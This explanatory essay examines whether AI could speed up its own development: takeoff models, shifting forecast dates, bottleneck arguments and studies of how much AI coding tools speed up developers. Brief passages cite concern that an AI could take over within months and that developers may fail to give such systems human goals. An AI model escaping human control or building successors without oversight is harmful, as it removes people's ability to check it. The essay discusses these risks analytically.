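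The ceiling is the point beyond which no algorithm can get more out of a given computer. Davidson and Houlden place it between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated research system. They base part of this estimate on the human brain, which uses roughly 10^24 computing operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the AI system takes 10^28, so matching human learning would save about four factors of ten. They expect considerable room for improvement beyond that, because a brain sees little data, much of it irrelevant, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. They say this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. For comparison, the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level has improved 700-fold since 2019, a little under three factors of ten.

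As software approaches the ceiling, further gains become harder to find, until no amount of research yields anything. The simulations therefore speed up, slow down and stop. Davidson and Houlden report these probabilities:

| Progress, in years at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here includes gains from both chips and software. They assume that software has supplied half of those gains, so making three years of progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software gains. OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They think thirty years of progress in one year would take a major change in how AI works.

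Much of the 57% seems to come from the initial jump in speed. Software has to progress six times as fast as before to cover three years of overall progress in one. Their range for the initial speed-up puts it above six in about 60% of cases, before any feedback has begun. After that, at their median values, each doubling is at first only about 3% shorter than the last, and progress begins to slow a sixth of the way to the ceiling. The typical simulation therefore shows a large one-time increase in speed that feedback keeps going for a while. This makes the forecast of three years in one less sensitive to whether λ exceeds β than the word "explosion" suggests. It depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which comes from small surveys and a simple formula. The 18% is different because ten years of progress in one requires both strong feedback and a distant ceiling.

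Another reason to distrust the initial jump is that full automation will not arrive overnight, and weaker AI systems will already have made the easier discoveries. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which the boost builds up over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They say the rise comes from the more favourable values they used, since that version starts earlier, when more discoveries remain. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

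### Growth that never becomes infinite

In the equation above, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation makes the rate of improvement depend on A raised to a power. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log A, growth is still eventually faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date. With a suitable constant, the number of zeros in A doubles every year, so A might go from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second, to 100 million in the third and to 10^16 in the fourth.

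Whether A reaches infinity in finite time depends on how quickly its rate of improvement grows as A rises. Each small step takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the rate of improvement at that level. The sum of these times over all the steps to infinity is finite if the rate is proportional to A^1.001, but infinite if it is proportional to A × log A.

Ord can imagine growth taking the A × log A form if A is the number of AI researchers and each gets a little more done when there are more colleagues to learn from. Kurzweil preferred the same form two decades earlier, partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But the range of such functions is narrow, and a little duplicated effort would push growth out of it. Ord says this result would be little more than a footnote if the equation did not have a second problem.

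The equation assumes that a discovery immediately makes the whole workforce more productive. In reality, AI systems do some research, the company uses the results to build a better system, and the new system takes over the research. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. If every round takes three months, there are four rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite gain, however large, so the total gain after any number of years is also finite.

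Suppose four rounds of improvement take a year and multiply A by 2, 4, 8 and 16 in turn. A rises about a thousandfold that year. If the pattern continues, it rises another 67 million-fold in the second year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date.

A true singularity needs infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the rounds have to shrink toward zero length fast enough for their total to be finite. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on add up to an unlimited total, so no singularity follows. Rounds that halve in length each time, as in Solomonoff's model of AI that designs its own chips, add up to a finite total. With rounds like those, adding the same amount in every round is enough to pass any level by a fixed date.

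Doubling time, the measure in the table above, can fall toward zero while generation time stays the same, because each round brings more doublings. In the example with λ at 0.6, the fiftieth doubling takes about a day. Training a new leading model takes about three months, so the company would find dozens of improvements before it had a new model to put them in. It could apply some immediately, such as faster code for running the existing model, but the smooth curve assumes it can apply them all immediately.

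Better algorithms can make training faster as well as make models more capable, which is a good but partial reply to the objection that training time would slow an intelligence explosion. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company uses a 30-fold gain in training efficiency partly to train a model with ten times as much effective compute and partly to cut the run from two months to about three weeks. Davidson and Houlden tested this reply by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. Meeting that requirement takes roughly one in six software doublings, but it barely changed the results. The estimated chance of three years of progress in one year was 57% with the requirement and 56% without it.

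Slow training is therefore a strong objection to a literal singularity but only a weak one to a burst of very fast progress. Ord doubts that any company could keep shortening the rounds of improvement forever. Some take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Others take months, such as improving the main training run, or seconds, such as changing the scaffold, the software that wraps around a model and lets it use tools. An AI could keep rewriting its own scaffold, but it would soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model also changed.

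If the rounds shorten to a minimum length and each improves A by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than under human researchers. Monthly rounds that each doubled efficiency would raise it about 4,000-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold now. Ord expects an explosion to pass through four stages: steady growth at human speed, acceleration as AI takes over the work, steady growth at machine speed, and a levelling off near some limit. He warns that avoiding a singularity does not make the process safe, because a tenfold speedup in research, even with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

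Ord's result also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognise while it was happening. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future path of the feedback, so neither a year of rising growth rates nor a slow year can settle the question. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

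### More researchers or better ones

The A in these equations stands for efficiency. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says nobody has yet modelled an actual explosion of intelligence.

The difference affects where the process ends up. A million copies of a competent researcher can try a million ideas, but it is not obvious that together they would have an idea that none of them could have alone. Ord regards the labour explosion as roughly a lower limit, because a company with that much AI labour could also use it to make AI more intelligent, and probably would. That is plausible, but the model does not imply it.

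Eth and Davidson try to account for intelligence by converting it into labour. If a smarter system increases research output as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count the improvement as one doubling. They think such gains have mattered more than pure efficiency gains, and they see this as a reason to expect stronger feedback. The conversion requires a judgement about how many ordinary researchers equal one brilliant one.

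Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He estimated that a million-fold rise in effective compute, about six years of growth at recent rates, might give a thousand times as many copies that think four times as fast and are also much more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AI systems, each matching a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast, would then end with 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. Each would exceed the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. The argument's step to superintelligence rests on this one researcher's estimate.

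Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Ord cautions that on other tasks, performance might level off however much effective compute a company has. The explosion could then produce AI that is superhuman at every task with a clear right answer and ordinary at the rest. AI research has fairly clear measures of success, so the feedback loop could be strong even if the result fell short of full superintelligence.

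### The AI Futures Project's dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. By January 2026, the group's revised model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

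Three months after that revision, the forecast dates began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their dates had hardly changed.

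In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Previously, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

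The main cause was an investigation at Anthropic by the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

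They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. Extending staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. None of these methods allowed for further acceleration as AI does more of the research, so if the forecasters are right about feedback, the dates are somewhat late. However, the staff members' estimates may be too optimistic.

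Lifland and colleagues' full model, which includes feedback, gave a date of February 2027. But the same model had implied that the current speed-up was very unlikely. They kept the model and used only the simulated histories that happened to match METR's estimate. If the model was wrong about how the world reached this point, its forecast deserves less trust. They looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

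The estimates also share much of their evidence. Several depend on data from one company, and METR's figure of 80% is a judgement whose basis outsiders cannot fully examine because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning from the public report. Agreement among the methods is therefore weaker support than it looks. The group's date for superintelligence has also moved from 2027 to 2034 and most of the way back in under two years. Honest forecasters revise their dates when the evidence is noisy, but these changes also suggest that another surprise could move the date again.

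Based on their forecast, Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Mathematics as a preview

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, came to a similar view in a different way. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, though many writers reserve the word for AI far beyond the best experts. He doesn't give probabilities for these dates.

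METR's findings helped change Patel's mind, but he puts particular weight on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 it struggled with school competitions, and in 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the autumn of 2026 it had solved, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Patel thinks AI research could change just as abruptly.

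Solving problems is only part of mathematics, and Ord has written that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this makes AI's record more impressive, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of proofs, whereas AI companies will use a recipe that trains a better model even if no one knows why it works. Patiently testing well-defined ideas is a minor part of mathematics but could be most of what AI research needs.

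Patel's example is the Transformer. Many of the researchers who published it in 2017 had already seen that attention, its central technique, made training easier to run in parallel. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks the Transformer could have been invented two years earlier. A system that tirelessly combined known ideas from neighbouring fields might have found it.

The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation, whereas testing a new training method may take a large experiment on scarce chips, and small experiments can mislead. People had also already identified famous mathematical problems worth solving. AI's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it can persist and make connections, but weaker evidence that it could run a research programme. Even so, Patel's point about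 what AI companies want is hard to dismiss. If most progress comes from trying many plausible changes and keeping the ones that work, AI needs less originality than critics suppose.

### How far other forecasters agree

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. This would be fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. Anthropic sells AI, which may bias his view of how fast it is improving, but the company has also called for the world to have the option of slowing development.

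Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He asks why people were convinced only after a visit from METR, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He thinks forecasters reacted suddenly to evidence that had built up gradually. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

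## The case that the gains will meet bottlenecks

The best-known sceptics expect AI to keep improving. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks it will continue to do so faster than almost any earlier technology. In a September 2026 essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he accepts that AI already surpasses people at games such as chess, is starting to do so in formal mathematics, and will some day improve itself without human help. But he argues that this need not lead to runaway improvement, because each step is harder than the last and the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar argument, predicting a year or more of rapid progress but no fast take-off.

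Naam relies largely on the AI companies' own figures. On coding tests, leading models usually complete tasks that take a person several hours. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the models reached an 80% success rate only on jobs that take a person about 15 minutes. Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap in results is too wide for that to explain. He also saw no sign in September that AI progress was speeding up. METR's November report on Anthropic has since weakened that point but not the rest of his case, because one speed-up doesn't show how hard the next will be to achieve.

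### Amdahl's law and weak links

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that processors can share. The remainder takes as long as ever and limits the whole. The same arithmetic applies to any job made of several steps. If a share p of the job becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

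If coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour job, making it ten times faster cuts the job to 73 hours, a speedup of 1.37 times. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, and the speedup would be only 1.43 times. But if AI makes 90% of the job ten times faster, the job takes 19 hours, a speedup of 5.3 times.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Gain if that share becomes ten times faster | Gain if that share takes no time |
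|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When coding is 30% of a job, a perfect coding tool speeds up the whole job only slightly more than a very good one does. Extending the very good tool to other parts of the job would help far more.

Amdahl's law treats a job as a fixed set of necessary steps, none of which can replace another. Economists use a more general measure, the elasticity of substitution, to describe how far an abundant input can make up for a scarce one. If the elasticity is above one, the abundant input can largely replace the scarce one, but if it is below one, the scarce input limits output. Charles Jones, whose growth equation the forecasters of an intelligence explosion use, calls such scarce and essential inputs weak links. With Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he argues that growth may depend less on what an economy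 does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates a very low elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort in software, 0.25. In a simple formula with that elasticity and equal starting weights for AI and human effort, doubling the AI input while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. With an elasticity of one, the first doubling would raise output by 41%, and there would be no ceiling.

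### One developer, one company, one economy

For a single developer, the bottlenecks are deciding what to build and checking the result. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite studies in which coding takes between 9% and 61% of developers' time. By Amdahl's law, if coding took no time, a developer would be between 1.1 and 2.6 times as fast. They argue that AI has shortened the coding, but that deciding what to build and delivering it take almost as long as before, and that someone still has to understand the program well enough to take responsibility for it.

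In Demirer and colleagues' data on 100,000 developers, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but the total time people spent using apps did not increase. So even code that passes review can be limited by another scarce input, users' attention.

A company that does AI research has the same two outer layers and also has to run experiments. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Research may have sped up by more than 1.6 times if the experiments were better chosen, and a token count measures spending more than useful work. Still, a huge rise in token use came with a much smaller rise in experiments, which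 depend partly on scarce compute.

Unreliability also slows a company. On tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. A project that chained 20 such tasks, with no chance to correct mistakes, would succeed about 5% of the time. Agents catch some of their own errors, so the true figure should be higher, but at present a person often catches them instead.

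Training data may become scarce too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate endless mathematics problems, keep those whose answers check out and train on them. Few kinds of work besides mathematics and code can be checked automatically, so AI could improve quickly at those two but more slowly at law, management or medicine.

Anthropic has published a chart of its own research in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none fully autonomously. Narayanan warned against taking the chart as a sign of an approaching explosion. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify, while people keep the essential work in between that is hard to write down. He notes that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster. He also worries that research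 may become less varied if researchers all consult similar models and end up with similar ideas. Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures.

In the wider economy, the bottlenecks include building sites, clinical trials and regulators. If designing a drug takes two years of a twelve-year programme, instant design makes the programme only 1.2 times as fast. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, recalls someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. That did not happen, and California still has a housing crisis.

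Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They divide the spread of a technology into stages: researchers find new methods, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can move only so fast, and they expect the last to take decades.

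In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan illustrated this with the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners who swapped the engine for an electric generator were disappointed. Electricity paid off once they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the floor around the assembly line. The change took 40 years and also required new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws.

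On this view, a laboratory breakthrough is not evidence against slow change elsewhere. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik separates better models from their wider effects, and suspects that better AI will remove fewer of the barriers between the two than people assume. Competition can also absorb the gains. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a dispute write twice as many documents, the case does not end any sooner.

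Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to superintelligence. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say self-improvement would not lead there because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system's technical design. This is much more convincing for deployment than for building. A hospital can't change its procedures quickly, but an AI company can put a better model to work on its own research within days, without involving customers or regulators. Chips and data would still limit the company, but they may slow research less than hospital procedures slow deployment.

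The paper concedes that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan made the same exception in his keynote, but added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### When a bottleneck gives way

The slow part of a job can shrink. Early AI tools completed lines of code as the programmer typed, while agents now manage files and propose finished changes. According to a 2026 blog commentary on *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, agents had twice the effect of autocomplete on the amount of software shipped. Under Amdahl's law, automation speeds up a job more as the remaining work shrinks. Completely automating the first 30% of a job makes it 1.43 times as fast, whereas going from 90% to 99% makes it ten times as fast again. The modest gains so far therefore don't show whether the bottlenecks are permanent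 or about to disappear.

The reply works for steps that are slow because AI does them badly. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why any human task, including managing other AIs, should stay out of reach, since a company can pay people to let it record their work and train a model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once AI can make a kind of decision, every competitor can use it for that too, so human judgement moves up to harder decisions. That may well keep engineers employed, but progress could still speed up greatly if people made only a few high-level decisions while the work beneath them ran a hundred times faster. Their point about accountability is harder to answer, because if the law or a company's own rules require a person to understand and approve each release, that step stays slow however good the AI becomes.

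People can also move to the work that remains. Suppose a company of 100 has 30 programmers, and coding no longer takes any labor. Output doesn't rise if the programmers then sit idle. If they can all do the other work equally well, 100 people do what used to occupy 70, and output rises by a factor of 1.43. This is the limit given by Amdahl's law, so moving people within the company can bring it to the limit but not past it. A single company or a booming industry can go past it by hiring workers from elsewhere, but an economy as a whole can't.

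A third reply is that bottlenecks move, so they don't set a fixed limit on progress. When one step speeds up, money and talent go to the next slow one. Suppose a 100-hour project consists of 50 hours of coding, 30 of review and 20 of waiting for experiments. If AI cut the coding time to zero, the project would take half as long. Making review ten times faster would then bring the total to 23 hours, 4.3 times as fast as the original. Waiting for experiments would take up 20 of those hours, so the company would have a strong reason to shorten that wait. If a chip shortage causes it, the two chip loops that Davidson and colleagues describe might help.

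This reply works when effort or better design can speed up the next slow step soon enough. New chip factories may not relieve a shortage until long after it begins, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years. An AI laboratory has fewer such steps than a hospital or a building firm, so the reply supports fast progress in AI better than fast growth in everything else.

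Naam doubts that adding more agents would get around these bottlenecks. He admits that the data are thin, but in the available experiments, adding agents solved many problems sooner, while the extra benefit on harder problems shrank quickly and sometimes disappeared. However, about 10,000 agents working at once produced the Millennium Prize proof, so a large team can solve a very hard problem, at least when a computer can check the answer.

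### Limits that people choose

People create some bottlenecks deliberately. A data centre needs land, electricity and planning permission, and residents who object to the noise, water use or strain on the grid can persuade a local council to refuse permission. One refusal may only send the developer to the next county, but total compute falls if refusals become common wherever there is spare power. Even a year's delay is long in an industry that moves this fast. Narayanan warned in his keynote that the political backlash against AI would grow if AI researchers simply accepted that machines would take over their work.

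He thinks the human bottleneck in research is good because it gives people regular chances to check what AI is doing. He also thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses. OpenAI has taken a similar position on fully autonomous self-improvement, writing that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely."

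Others want to slow the whole field. Anthropic has said an effective slowdown would probably be good, and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has said something similar, according to mtslive's *6/4* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in work on AI capabilities and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so competitors could discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month.

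Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that laws should keep people in practical control of AI development. But he fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead governments to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine and to treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, although researchers have long worked that way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants to go much further than Amodei. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and calls for a pause until methods of aligning and securing AI are much better.

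Smith thinks a slowdown would achieve little. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he reasons that if an intelligence explosion begins when AI reaches some level of ability, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He believes that governments could slow progress if they were frightened enough, but never halt it completely. Christiano wants the extra time for work on alignment and security, but Smith expects that work to fall behind at once if progress turns explosive, whenever that happens.

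## How much AI tools speed up software work

The arguments for and against acceleration both depend on how much AI speeds up software developers. Published estimates from outside the AI companies range from a 19% slowdown to a job finished in about a hundredth of the usual engineer time. The estimates differ mostly because the studies were done at different times, looked at different kinds of work and measured different things.

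### METR's trial of 2025

The slowdown comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

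Each programmer listed jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on that job. Because the jobs were listed before the flip, nobody could make AI look better by splitting the work done with it into smaller jobs. The 246 jobs took about two hours each, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. Most participants who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

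In a study by METR, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well. Someone who has worked on a project for five years knows many things about it that nobody has written down, and the AI had no access to that knowledge.

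Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, since programmers on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might gain a lot. The sample was also small, and the uncertainty range for the extra time taken ran from 2% to 39%. The tools tested are now old. Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, compared with about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. The trial is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but it doesn't show how AI affects programmers' speed in late 2026.

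### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI (1.22 times as fast), while the new recruits took 4% less (1.04 times as fast). The uncertainty ranges for both groups included no effect.

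By then, many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back jobs they did not want to do without AI. One avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the jobs for which the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each job took.

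The trial therefore lost many of the people and jobs with the most to gain from AI. METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound and calls them "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up. An outside reanalysis supports the view that the bias lowers the estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on jobs where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially. Jobs that people withheld because they expected even more from AI might have shown larger gains, but nobody measured them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed programmers up materially and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

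### What happens in whole companies

Large companies can follow thousands of programmers at once, but they usually count output instead of timing jobs. The common unit is the pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that colleagues normally review before merging. The largest randomised evidence comes from 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm, where those using an earlier generation of AI assistants completed 26% more tasks on average. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers got most of the benefit, while senior developers who knew their codebase got little or none, much like METR's programmers.

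*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a later Microsoft study, followed engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the first full week of January 2026. It used data from colleagues who never used either tool to predict how many changes the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an uncertainty range of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a false rollout date three months earlier and found no effect, as expected.

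The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of these tools, and keen engineers may have adopted the tools first. But the 24% gain is relative to colleagues who already had AI in their code editors, so the gain over working without AI should be larger.

In June 2025 another company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so splitting the work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase in pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of it.

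Part of the doubling reflects changes across the whole company. He and colleagues' preferred estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, gave about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither was clearly different from no effect. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

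The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review replaced the missing human review. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a rise in sudden failures but little evidence about whether the code will be harder to maintain in three years. Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

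In 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, found in data from many companies that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them. Dubach, who cites these figures, adds that the standard measures of how well organisations deliver software did not change. By May 2026 the Faros panel covered 22,000 developers. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than the gains.

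These comparisons are not randomised, and teams that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways. Faros and He et al. disagree about quality, perhaps because reversed changes are a much cruder measure of it than bug reports. They agree that review has become the slow step, which by Amdahl's law limits the gains from speeding up coding further.

### What people report about themselves

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed, meaning how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more their work was worth with AI. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

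The speedup people report from AI differs from the increase in the value of their work because AI changes which jobs they do. Suppose a researcher's main job fills her 40-hour week. With AI it takes 30 hours, and she uses the other ten to build a dashboard for her data, which would have taken 40 hours by hand. She has done 80 hours' worth of work in 40, so she reports that AI has doubled her speed. But she would never have spent 40 hours on the dashboard. It is probably worth more than ten hours of her time and less than 40, so the value of her week is between 1.25 and 2 times what it was.

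Work that people would otherwise have skipped is still a real gain, but it is worth less than the hours it would have taken by hand. One Microsoft engineer, for example, told Murphy-Hill and colleagues about splitting a huge test project into five files, a change the engineer would never have attempted before. The bias can also be in the other direction, understating the gain, if AI lets someone do a valuable job that was previously beyond them.

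Self-reports also overstate the time AI saves because people have to guess how long a job would have taken without it, and they seldom have a record to check against. Dubach suggests that AI feels fast because code appears at once, while people don't notice the minutes they spend correcting it. Some programmers in the 2025 trial said AI made the work take less effort, which could easily be mistaken for saving time.

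METR's own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey. METR also examined the seven people who answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

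The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. If the survey's respondents overestimated by as much, someone who believes that AI has halved the time a job takes would really be saving about 10%. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, but the possibility makes the survey weak evidence on its own.

### Which way each measure errs

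*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counts 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants. A typical study uses about five. The most common kinds of measure are biased in predictable directions.

| Measure | Usual error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Far too high | AI tends to write more code for the same job |
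| Merged pull requests | Usually too high | The count leaves out extra review, later repairs and the value of each change |
| Time per task, in a trial | Now too low | People hold back the jobs where AI helps most |
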